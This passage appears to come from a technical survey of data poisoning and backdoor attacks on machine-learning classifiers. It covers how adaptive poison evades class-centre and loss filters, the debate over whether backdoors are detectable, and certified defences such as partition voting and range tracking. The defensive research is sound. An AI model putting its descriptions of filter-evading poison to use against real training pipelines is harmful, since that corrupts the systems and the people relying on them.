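Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, the penalty on large weights, generally increased the error when the defender used the class-centre filter, even though regularisation limits how far one example can move the model. They explain that a heavily penalised model has too little freedom to fit both the poison and the honest data. Suppose the 30 poisoned emails also share an odd word, such as "zebra". A lightly penalised model can fit them with a weight of 2 on "zebra", without changing the weight on "invoice". If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, this adds a penalty of 4, whereas a weight of 1 on each word adds only 2. A strong penalty therefore shifts some of the weight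 to "invoice", which makes the model more likely to classify honest invoices as spam.

Weak regularisation is not a reliable defence either. When the defender used a tenth of the penalty the attacker expected, the error from one attack fell below 10%, but another attack still caused 22% error. A stronger penalty sometimes helped the loss filter, because poison designed for one model can have a high loss under a different one.

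### How far the result extends

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, which few real attackers would know. When the researchers changed the defender's loss function or training algorithm after the attacker had chosen the poison, the attacks remained effective against every filter except the loss filter, which greatly reduced the damage. An attacker who is unsure of the model could compensate by choosing poison with an even lower loss.

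The experiments cover only linear models, for which training has a single optimum that the attacker can calculate. With a neural network, poison that works for one random starting point might fail for another. The filters were also fully automatic, whereas a person might notice that the words in a poisoned email don't form sentences.

Koh and colleagues doubt that a better detector of unusual examples would solve the problem. Even a detector built with exact knowledge of the honest distribution would have to accept any point that honest data could contain, and in many dimensions such points can move an average a long way. The poisoned points may still be detectable as a group, for example through the excess variance that the filter for robust means tests for. Researchers disagree about whether effective poison always leaves such a trace.

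### The case that effective poison leaves a trace

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, argue that it must. Their test compares two models, one trained on data known to be clean and one on the suspect data. Each model gives every possible label for an input a p-value, which is the share of reference examples that fit their own labels at least as badly as the input fits that label. The test rules out labels with a p-value at or below a threshold, such as 0.05, and flags the input as poisoned if the two models have no remaining label in common.

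For example, the table gives p-values for a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it.

| Model | Stop | Speed limit | Give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Trained on data with a strong backdoor | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Trained on data with a weaker backdoor | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

With the strong backdoor, "stop" is the only label left under the clean model and "speed limit" is the only one left under the suspect model, so the test flags the photograph.

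The limit on false alarms requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. If nobody has poisoned the data, each model rules out the true label at most 5% of the time, so the two models leave no label in common at most 10% of the time. Esfandiari and colleagues also treat the two datasets as independent, which lowers the limit to 9.75%.

The claim that effective poison is always detectable follows from their definition of "effective". An attack is effective on an input only if the clean model rules out the attacker's label and the poisoned model rules out every other label, so no label remains possible under both models. The weaker backdoor in the table does not meet this definition. It makes the model read the stop sign as a speed limit, but neither model rules out "stop", so the test misses the attack.

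The argument also requires that the model assign one of a fixed set of labels, that the attacker alter existing examples instead of adding new ones, and that the defender test an input on which the attack works. In the experiments, the clean reference data were the entire training set before poisoning. A defender with such a set could train on it, so the test is most useful for checking whether someone has altered a dataset since it was last verified. Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how little clean data would be enough.

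The tests used patch triggers on CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, with 500 clean and 500 triggered images not used to train the models. The table gives percentages for a threshold of 0.05.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Attack success | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 69 | 48 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 98 | 6.4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
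| Traffic signs | 0.002 | 1.5 | 99.7 | 0.2 |
| Traffic signs | 0.01 | 88 | 27.5 | 0.2 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 100 | 1.7 | 0 |

These poisoning rates understate the number of poisoned images. The researchers poisoned a new random sample in each pass through the data, so a rate of 0.002% on CIFAR-10 meant one image per pass but up to 200 different images over the whole training run.

The test caught more of the triggered images when the attack was more successful, as the argument predicts. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports the same pattern for patch triggers with a different detection method. Esfandiari and colleagues also tested Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly alters some training images, without changing their labels, to make the model misclassify one chosen image. The attack succeeded in 35% of trials. The test missed 9% of the attacked images and had a false positive rate of 3%.

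### The case that a trigger is just another feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that a defender who has only the suspect data cannot tell a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then shifted the trained model's predictions towards "cat". An unpoisoned collection could also happen to contain many cats in hats, so the data alone do not reveal an attack.

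Some triggers exist without any poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to an image makes a CIFAR-10 model more likely to label it "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data contain natural counterparts of most injected backdoors.

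Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defence has to rely on an assumption about the clean data or the attack. They identify four that earlier defences relied on, and each of these assumptions can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's representations | An attacker who knows this can make them overlap |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | A hat can be large and still look natural |
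| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data | Poison with correct labels may be compatible with the clean data |
| The features that the model needs appear in more examples than the attacker controls | Many useful features are rare |

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature, such as its confidence in their label, when $k$ training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is

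$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

If an eleventh image with a red square raises the model's confidence from 0.60 to 0.70, while an eleventh image with grass raises it from 0.900 to 0.901, the red square is 100 times as strong as the grass. The researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data to estimate these effects for one backdoor on CIFAR-10.

The justification for assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature is that any stronger feature would itself make a better backdoor, so a defence would have no reason to remove the trigger first. But a clean dataset also has a strongest feature, and a defender who always removed the examples containing it could lose legitimate data, such as all the photographs of a rare dog breed.

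Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that a defender who knows the clean distribution exactly still cannot detect every backdoor. Suppose honest records are spread evenly over a million possible values, and the attacker's records over a random half of them. A defender who does not know which half can notice the attack only because the attacker's records repeat more often, and in a small dataset almost nothing repeats. By their theorem, a detector that must handle every attack with this much overlap needs at least about 900 training examples to reduce its error rate from 50%, the rate for guessing, to 10%. For small colour photographs, which have about $10^{7398}$ possible values, it would need more than $10^{3600}$ examples.

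### Which assumptions separate the two sides

| | Esfandiari and colleagues | Khaddaj and colleagues | Pichler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender knows about clean data | A dataset known to be clean | Nothing beyond the suspect data | The exact clean distribution |
| What the attack must do | Leave the attacker's label as the only plausible one on the tested input | Make the model respond to the trigger | Draw examples from a sufficiently different distribution, whatever the effect on the model |
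| Conclusion | The attack is detectable | The trigger looks like an honest feature unless the defender assumes more | No detector works against every attack |

The results are compatible. If the defender has the ImageNet photographs from before the attack, a model trained on them will not associate hats with cats, so the two-model test could flag a dog in a hat. Without those photographs, the defender cannot tell whether the hats are an attack. The tennis ball affects both models equally, so the test would not flag it. By Esfandiari and colleagues' definition, it is not poison because nobody changed the data. Pichler and colleagues give the defender better information about clean data, but require the detector to catch even attacks that do not change the model's answers. They stress that detection can still work in specific cases.

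Noticing an attack is also easier than removing it. A defender with enough verified emails would soon see that the poisoned Enron filter makes eight times as many mistakes as a clean one, but the extra mistakes would not show which 124 emails were responsible.

### How to test a filter

None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried could get past the five filters. A researcher who tested only those attacks would have concluded that the filters work. A convincing test therefore needs an adaptive attack.

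An evaluation also needs to cover several poisoning rates, because testing only at a high rate can miss a weakness at a lower one. In the traffic-sign experiment, the attack barely worked at 0.002%. At 0.01% it succeeded 88% of the time, and the test missed more than a quarter of the triggered images. At 1% the test caught nearly all of them.

A real defender must set the threshold before seeing the attack, so the researcher should too. At the 0.01% rate, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 raised the share of missed images from 27.5% to 43.8%.

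Pichler and colleagues observe that researchers test almost all backdoor defences only on poisoned models and don't report how often the defences raise false alarms on clean ones. Abbasi and colleagues recommend that evaluations include adaptive attacks and report false positive rates, the computation required and any loss of accuracy on clean data.

Three recent papers meet these standards only in part.

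| Paper | Attack designed against the defence | Poisoning rates | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esfandiari and colleagues (2025) | No | 0.002% to 1% for patches, 1.1% for Witches' Brew | Three values for patches, a different one for Witches' Brew |
| Han and colleagues (2026), on SAGE | No | 1% in the main CIFAR-10 tests | 0.5 |
| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2026), on BayesClean | No | Up to 45% | The same two limits for every dataset and rate |

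Three papers are too few to represent the field, but none of them includes an adaptive attack, the test that the five older filters failed. Such a test can be quick for linear models. Koh and colleagues' fastest attack raised the error on Enron to 17% in 27 seconds.

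## Can a limit on the attacker's influence be proved?

A certificate covers every attack within a stated budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas even an adaptive test covers only the attacks somebody has tried. But no certificate can guarantee more than the best possible learner could achieve, and for one kind of poisoning a simple formula gives that limit.

### A limit for every learner

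Kearns and Li studied malicious noise. Honest examples arrive one at a time, and with probability $\eta$ the attacker may replace the current one with any features and any label. The learner has to bring its error below $e$ for every possible distribution of honest data. Learning theorists often set this demanding standard because, as Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, little may be known about the setting in which a learner will work. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can meet it if

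$$\eta \ge \frac{e}{1+e}.$$

To guarantee an error below 10%, for example, the noise rate has to stay below 9.1%.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a proof that needs only two kinds of input. Suppose 90% of emails are personal letters, which are certainly legitimate, and 10% are newsletters, which are either all spam or all legitimate. In a typical set of 1,100 examples, the attacker has replaced 100 with wrongly labelled newsletters. The other 1,000 contain 900 letters and 100 correctly labelled newsletters, so the learner sees 100 newsletters marked "spam" and 100 marked "legitimate", whichever label is correct. However much data it receives, a learner that classifies newsletters correctly in one case gets them wrong in the other, and in that case misclassifies 10% of all mail.

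If noise affects a fraction $\eta$ of the training data, no learner can guarantee an error below $\eta/(1-\eta)$, which is 3.1% for 3% noise. Existing defences do much worse. With 3% poison, attacks by Koh and colleagues raised the error on film reviews by 17 percentage points despite the filters.

The attacker in the example succeeds by creating extra newsletters. An attacker who could change only the labels of randomly selected examples would mislabel about 9% of the newsletters. Diochnos shows that learners can tolerate this kind of label noise at any rate below 50%. But a poisoning attacker usually chooses which examples to relabel, and could mislabel half of the newsletters by changing only 5% of the data.

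### A limit for one dataset and one filter

Steinhardt and colleagues calculate how much damage an attacker can do to a linear classifier when a filter fixes in advance the set $F$ of allowed points. For any parameters $\theta$, let

$$U(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y),$$

where the sum covers the $n$ clean points and $\epsilon$ is the number of poisoned points per clean one. Whichever $\theta$ the defender tries, the trained model's average loss on the clean data cannot exceed $U(\theta)$. The argument is the same as for the bound by Suya and colleagues: training minimises the total loss, so the trained model's total is no higher than the total for $\theta$. Their bound always takes the clean model as $\theta$, whereas Steinhardt and colleagues look for the $\theta$ that gives the lowest limit.

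Suppose there are 30 poisoned points per 100 clean ones. A $\theta$ with a clean loss of 0.02 and a worst allowed loss of 0.6 gives a limit of 0.20. Another, with a clean loss of 0.05 and a worst allowed loss of 0.1, gives a limit of 0.08. The defender can use the lower limit. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a loss limit of 0.08 also limits the error to 8%.

Steinhardt and colleagues find a good $\theta$ by repeatedly looking for the allowed point with the highest loss and adjusting the model to fit it along with the clean data. The points they find also form an attack. If that attack raises the loss almost to the limit, the defender knows that no other attack could do much more damage.

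The limit is approximate because it assumes that the loss on new data is close to the loss on the training data, and that removing honest points barely changes the model. The second assumption may not hold for the cut-offs the researchers use to illustrate the filter, which are set at the 70th percentile of the clean data and would remove at least 30% of the honest points. The calculation also requires clean data, so the researchers recommend it for assessing a defence during design, not for guaranteeing the performance of a system in use.

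The filter in their experiments combined the class-centre and slab scores. They tested one version that used the true class centres and another that estimated them from the poisoned data. The table shows the classifier's error with 30 poisoned points per 100 clean ones.

| Dataset | Certified limit, true centres | Worst attack found, true centres | Worst attack found, estimated centres |
|---|---|---|---|
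| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 7% | At most 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 10% | At most 4% | 22% |

The estimated centres did much worse because the attacker can move them. Suppose the filter accepts points within 5 units of a class centre. If the centre is fixed, poison can lie at most 5 units from it. If the centre is estimated, and poison makes up a share $q$ of the class and all lies at one point a distance $a$ from the true centre, the estimated centre moves by $qa$. The poison is then only $(1-q)a$ from the estimated centre, so the attacker can place it up to $5/(1-q)$ from the true one. With 30 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, and all the poison in one of two equal classes, $q$ is 37.5% and the limit rises to 8 units. With 5 poisoned points it rises only to 5.5. This fits the finding that both image datasets remained certifiably safe with up to 5% poison. Moving a centre also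 turns the line between the two centres, so the slab filter checks the wrong direction.

The text datasets were vulnerable even when the filter knew the true centres. Adding 3 poisoned reviews per 100 clean ones raised the error on the film reviews from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to the many irrelevant words, which give the attacker more room without further separating the classes. The certified limits for text were much higher than the damage the attacks caused, partly because the limits allow fractional word counts, which no real document can have.

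### Voting by separately trained models

A limit on average loss does not guarantee the model's prediction for any particular input. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead certifies each prediction separately.

1. Compute a number from each training example with a fixed rule called a hash function, and use it to assign the example to one of $k$ groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
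3. For a new input, let all $k$ models vote and return the most popular answer.

The hash that assigns each example to a group must depend only on that example, so that adding or removing one changes only one group. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values. They also sort each group and fix the random seed to make training repeatable, because otherwise a model's vote could change even though its data had not.

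In the worst case, one inserted or deleted example switches one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the answer cannot change after

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where $t$ is 0 if a tie goes to the original winner and 1 if it goes to the runner-up. With more than two possible answers, the defender checks each rival and takes the smallest result.

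Suppose 250 models give 150 votes to "stop sign", 60 to "speed limit" and 40 to other signs. If 44 votes switch from "stop sign" to "speed limit", "stop sign" still leads by 106 to 104, but a 45th switch ties them at 105. The certificate therefore covers 44 inserted or deleted examples, or 45 if "stop sign" wins ties. Altering an existing example amounts to deleting one and inserting another, which can affect two groups, so the certificate covers only 22 alterations.

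The defender can compute this certificate from data that may already contain poison. If the actual dataset gives a vote of 150 to 60 and differs from the clean one by at most 44 insertions or deletions, the clean dataset would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, since the certificate shows only that the poison did not change it.

The last column of the table gives the number of changes at which half of the test images still have a correct and certified answer.

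| Data | Changes covered | Models | Accuracy of one model (%) | Clean accuracy of the vote (%) | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | Insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions and deletions | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
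| Traffic signs | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| Handwritten digits | Label changes | 3,000 | 57.7 | 93.9 | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label changes | 1,000 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 392 |
| Traffic signs | Label changes | 400 | 83.6 | 95.8 | 176 |

On CIFAR-10, nine images are only 0.018% of the training set. Using more models did not help, because each then had too few images to learn from. The results are much better when the attacker can change only labels, because the defender can trust the images. All the models can then share features learned from the whole set of images without labels, and each needs only a few labels of its own (about 50 with 1,000 models on CIFAR-10).

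*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also applies to an image with a backdoor trigger. If the clean models would classify the triggered image correctly by a wide enough margin, a small amount of poison cannot change the result. The defence does not protect against a trigger that already works on clean models.

### Later voting schemes

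*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data into smaller parts and uses each part in training several models. A poisoned example then affects several models at once, but some of them may already have voted for the attacker's answer, so the attacker gains no votes from them.

*Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round in which every model votes for one of the two leading answers. In the traffic-sign example, suppose 30 of the 40 models that voted for other signs score "stop sign" higher than "speed limit". The second round is then 180 to 70, and the attacker must switch about 55 votes instead of 45. The full certificate must also cover attacks on the first round, where the attacker might eliminate the winner or bring a different rival into the run-off. When it appeared, the method had the highest certified accuracy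 against general poisoning.

Some data, such as citation networks, are hard to divide. A model classifies each paper in the network partly from its links to other papers, and splitting the network cuts many of those links. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that simply dividing the labels of one such network among 100 models reduced clean accuracy to just over 20%. Its own training method restored accuracy to 70–80% in most cases. On smaller datasets where the attacker could change both labels and links, however, the defender could use only about 10 models, and almost no predictions were certified against even one change.

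### Random subsets and random labels

Bagging trains each model on a random subset of the data and has the models vote on the answer. Suppose an attacker has replaced 50 of 50,000 examples and each model trains on 100 random ones. About 90.5% of the subsets contain no poison, so the attack can change any answer's share of the vote by at most about 9.5 percentage points. If the clean result would have been 60% to 30%, the winner still leads by at least 50.5% to 39.5%. The defender has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of models, so the certificate holds only with high probability. In Levine and Feizi's comparison on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, bagging certified the median test image against fewer changes than their own method did.

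Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the training data and returns the answer that the resulting models give most often. Rosenfeld and colleagues' version protects against label changes by flipping each label with a fixed probability. If that probability is 40%, a given noisy label is at most 1.5 times (0.6/0.4) as likely under one original label as under the other, so an attacker who changes one label can change the probability of any result by at most that factor. For linear classifiers, the researchers calculate the outcome directly instead of training thousands of models. Levine and Feizi report that this method tolerated 175 label changes on CIFAR-10, while their own tolerated 392.

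Adding noise to the images gives much weaker certificates. Another smoothing method's certificate covered a total change equivalent to at most two pixels across 13,007 training images.

### From one record to many

Differential privacy was designed to hide whether a person's record is in a dataset, and its limit on one record's influence has an exact form. Let $A(D)$ be the random result of training on dataset $D$. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of results $S$, differential privacy requires

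$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\gamma}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S].$$

The privacy literature usually writes $\varepsilon$ for $\gamma$. A smaller $\gamma$ means a stricter limit.

The bound extends to $k$ records by changing them one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability by at most $e^\gamma$, so $k$ changes multiply it by at most $e^{k\gamma}$. Suppose training on clean data produces a model that misclassifies a particular email 1% of the time, and $\gamma$ is 0.1.

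| Records changed | Largest possible chance of misclassification |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 7.4% |
| 40 | 55% |
| 50 | No limit below 100% |

The limit grows exponentially because the worst case assumes that every record shifts the probability as far as possible in the same direction. With $\gamma=8$, one record could multiply the probability by almost 3,000, so the guarantee would be useless against even the smallest attack.

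Training with clipped, noisy gradients usually satisfies a weaker form of differential privacy that also allows a small extra probability $\delta$. For $k$ records, this term can grow to $k\,e^{(k-1)\gamma}\,\delta$. If $\delta$ is 1 in 100,000 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, it reaches almost 7% for 50 records. The real effect of the poison may be much smaller than these limits, but differential privacy alone does not prove that it is.

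### Tracking every model the attacker could produce

Another approach calculates, at each training step, a range for each parameter that contains every value the attacker could cause. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) uses these ranges to certify individual predictions. If every model within these ranges makes the same prediction for an input, no poisoning within the assumed limits can change that prediction.

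Suppose a model has one parameter and trains on 100 examples, of which the attacker can replace two. If every gradient lies between −1 and 1, the attacker can change the average gradient by at most 0.04. With a step size of 0.1, this changes the parameter by at most 0.004 in the first step. In later steps, the gradients of the honest examples are uncertain too, because they depend on a parameter the attacker may already have changed.

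Simple range arithmetic also exaggerates the uncertainty. Suppose the parameter $\theta$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and a training step subtracts a tenth of it. The true range after the step is 0.81 to 0.99. But range arithmetic treats $\theta$ and $0.1\,\theta$ as unrelated numbers, so it combines the smallest $\theta$ with the largest subtraction, and vice versa. This gives a range of 0.79 to 1.01, which is wider than the original range, although the true range has narrowed. After 50 such steps, the calculated range would be about 117 times its original width.

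*MIBP-Cert* (2024) reports that such growth often makes this kind of training diverge. It instead finds exact ranges for each step by solving an optimisation problem that tracks how the quantities depend on one another. Doing this for the whole training run at once would take too much computation, so it keeps only the parameter ranges between steps. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applies range tracking to poisoning, deletion of training data and differential privacy. It assumes that the starting parameters and the order of the data are fixed, and that the attacker cannot change settings such as the step size or the number of steps.

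These methods still work only on a small scale. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues write in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) that range tracking can stop giving useful limits after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes, and that researchers have tested it only on small networks. An earlier exact method for label changes could handle only a few hundred training examples.

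Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a faster exact method for label changes, which can handle datasets the size of CIFAR-10. It applies to an idealised network of infinite width, and training such a network is mathematically equivalent to training a simpler kind of model. They use the method to improve the voting certificate, which normally assumes that one changed label can switch any model's vote.

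Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the winner. The ordinary certificate covers three label changes. If switching each of the eight models takes 20 changed labels, the attacker needs 80 changes to switch four votes, so a certificate that takes this into account covers 79. On CIFAR-10, this method with 10 models certified up to 26.5% more label changes for the median test image than the ordinary certificate did with 1,000 models. Real networks of finite width required the looser range-tracking method.

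### How much poison can a task tolerate?

With ordinary voting certificates, a defender wants as many models as possible, but each model needs enough data to be accurate. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that this trade-off reflects a general limit. If the best learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input correctly, then no defence with $N$ training examples can tolerate more than the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. With 50,000 training examples and a task that needs 500, the limit would be on the order of 100.

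If $N/n$ of the $N$ examples are poisoned, a random sample of $n$ will contain about one of them, so even a sample just large enough to learn from is usually contaminated. The newsletter example follows the same pattern. If newsletters are a share $e$ of all mail, a sample needs about $1/e$ emails to include one, and an attacker can confuse the learner with roughly $eN$ false ones.

If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence. A defender who divides the data into $N/n$ groups of $n$ examples gets accurate models from most groups, and an attacker has to corrupt a fixed share of the groups. Improving the defence then means finding models that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues did this by training on a wider variety of altered copies of each image. On CIFAR-10 the models reached the same accuracy with half the data, and the number of changes the vote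 could tolerate roughly doubled. On traffic signs they needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and the number of tolerated changes more than tripled.

Wang and colleagues prove the pattern for two simple tasks. In one, the examples already form $k$ perfect groups and the learner only has to match each group to a label, which takes on the order of $k$ examples. This may help to explain an unusually strong result by Levine and Feizi, since very few correct labels are enough if the images separate well without labels. A special version of their defence distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s with 95.5% accuracy, and every correct answer was certified against 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007.

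They also study classes that follow normal distributions. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between two distributions, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. An attacker can disguise one as the other by changing about $\Delta N$ examples. A learner needs at least on the order of $1/\Delta$ clean examples to tell them apart, and may need many more. In the earlier example of two normal distributions with means 0.132 apart, a learner needs about 380 clean examples to identify the right one 90% of the time. Under the conjecture, the tolerance would then be around 0.3% of the data, while the median tolerates almost 5%. This gap widens as the means get closer, so for such tasks the conjecture seems to underestimate what a defence can do.

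The conjecture concerns one input at a time. Suya and colleagues argue that it overestimates the power of indiscriminate attacks, because a set of poisoned examples that changes the model's answer on one input may not change its answers on all the others.

### Counting the labels behind one prediction

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many training labels an attacker must change to make a linear classifier give a chosen answer on one input. It defines a dataset's robustness for that input as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the attacker's answer.

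Suppose points at 1, 2 and 3 have the label "refuse" and points at 5, 6 and 7 have the label "approve". To get "refuse" at 6.5, an attacker has to relabel the points at 5 and 6, so the robustness is 2. Finding the exact number is NP-hard in general, so Gupta and colleagues calculate lower and upper limits instead.

The lower limit comes from dividing the data into small parts, finding the exact number of label changes needed for each part and adding the results. The sum can't be too high, because any classifier that fits the whole relabelled dataset also fits each part. The upper limit comes from using a modified training procedure to look for a classifier that gives the attacker's answer. In tests on 15 datasets, the method's reported results show that average robustness can be as low as 3%. In a collection of thousands of handwritten digits, changing two labels was enough for a linear classifier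 to fit all the labels and read a particular 0 as a 4.

That result does not prove that two changes would fool a real system. Other linear classifiers may fit the same labels and still classify the digit as 0, and the definition does not specify which one training will produce. Real training may also leave some errors on the training data, and then the lower limit is not a certificate for the resulting model. If no linear classifier fits the clean data perfectly, the count includes labels that the classifier would get wrong without any attack.

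Gupta and colleagues also suggest using the method to challenge decisions. A rejected loan applicant could ask which few training labels would have to change for the model to approve the loan, then check whether those labels were correct.

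## What do these defences cost when the data are clean?

A defender rarely knows whether the data contain poison, so the defence has to run either way. Even when the data are clean, it can reduce precision, throw away good examples and use computing time.

### Precision

Statisticians use efficiency to measure how much precision an estimator loses on clean data. Efficiency is the variance of the best possible estimator divided by the variance of the estimator in use. For $n$ observations from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimator is the mean, with variance $\sigma^2/n$. The median's variance is about $\pi\sigma^2/(2n)$ in large samples, so its efficiency is about $2/\pi$, or 64%. The median therefore needs about 57% more observations to match the mean's precision.

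Huber's estimator loses much less. On standard normal data $X$ its variance is $V(k)/n$, where

$$V(k)=\frac{E[\min(X^2,k^2)]}{P(|X|<k)^2}$$

and $k$ is the distance beyond which a point's pull stops growing. The usual setting, $k=1.345$, gives $V=1.053$ and an efficiency of 95%. The table compares this cost with the largest shift an attacker can cause by adding points until they make up 5% of a large dataset.

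| $k$ | Extra clean data needed | Largest shift from 5% poison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 57% | 0.066 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 0.069 |
| 1 | 11% | 0.077 |
| 1.345 | 5% | 0.086 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.110 |
| 3 | Under 0.1% | 0.158 |
| No limit (the mean) | 0 | Unlimited |

Moving from the median to $k=1.345$ removes nearly all of the need for extra data and raises the largest shift by less than a third. Raising $k$ above 2 adds almost no precision, but the shift keeps growing. The best choice also depends on the size of the dataset. With 100 observations, the mean's random error is about 0.1, as large as most of the shifts in the table, so efficiency matters. With a million observations the error is 0.001, so a defender worried about 5% poison can use the median despite its lower efficiency.

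The constant $k$ is in units of the honest data's standard deviation, which the defender also has to estimate. A few extreme points can inflate the ordinary standard deviation, which raises the cap, so practitioners often use 1.48 times the median absolute deviation instead.

These figures assume normally distributed data. If large errors are more common, a robust estimator can be more precise than the mean even without an attack. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and thicker tails, the median needs half as much data as the mean for the same precision. On the clean warfarin data, Huber regression had a slightly lower error than ridge regression.

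With many dimensions and few examples, a filter can mistake clean data for poisoned data. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, examined filters that start removing points when the variance in some direction exceeds $1+3\tau\log(1/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the assumed poisoning rate. For a rate of 10%, this threshold is 1.69. But the largest variance in a clean normal sample of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions is typically about $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$, which is 4 when $d=n$. The filter would therefore start removing points from a clean dataset.

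Anderson and Phillips add a term of size $\sqrt{d/n}$ to the threshold. With this and similar changes, the better methods usually came close to the error of averaging only the clean points, even with very little data, if the clean data were roughly normally distributed.

### When poison is rare

Filters also remove good examples, and the rarer the poison, the more good examples they remove for each poisoned one. Suppose 250 of a million documents are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poison with a false positive rate of 1%. It removes 225 poisoned documents, misses 25, and removes about 9,998 good ones, so only about 2% of the documents it removes are poisoned.

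The same filter looks much better when a larger share of the test data is poisoned. In SAGE's CIFAR-10 tests, where 1% of the images were poisoned, about half or more of the images SAGE removed were poisoned. With the same detection and false positive rates, it would remove 240 poisoned documents and 6,000 to 10,000 good ones from the million documents.

Whether 25 surviving poisoned documents are acceptable depends on how many the attack needs to do harm. If the attack only shifts an average, even the original 250 would hardly matter. A backdoor might need 100 examples, or only 10. Suppose the filter's scores for good and poisoned documents follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the filter performs as described above. The defender can then set the threshold according to how many survivors would be harmless.

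| Survivors the defender can accept | Share of poison to catch | Good documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | About 400 |
| 25 | 90% | About 10,000 |
| 10 | 96% | About 32,000 |
| 1 | 99.6% | About 170,000 |

Reducing the number of poisoned documents that survive the filter from 100 to 1 means discarding more than 400 times as many good documents. A defender who doesn't know how many poisoned documents it takes to cause harm can't tell which row to choose, even if the detection rate is high.

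Han and colleagues list three requirements for a filter: it must stop the attack, keep accuracy close to that of a model trained on clean data, and discard little data. A filter that discards most of the dataset meets only the first. They report that filters without verified examples or trusted labels tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poison.

### Guessing the poisoning rate

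Many defences need an assumed poisoning rate to decide how much data to remove. To measure the effect of a wrong guess, Müller and colleagues added 4% poison to three regression datasets and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. The error on separate test data rose whether the guess was too low or too high. Low guesses left poison in the training set, and high guesses removed honest points that the model needed. Practitioners usually choose such a setting by comparing several values on held-out data, but here the held-out data may contain poison too.

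*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) recommends guessing high. Its defence, Proda, fits a regression to each of many small random groups of points, keeps the points closest to each fit, refits, and returns the set with the lowest error. The table shows its mean squared error on house prices, where the clean data gave 0.03.

| True poisoning rate | Error when assuming 10% | Error when assuming 20% |
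|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 12% | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| 20% | 0.075 | 0.005 |

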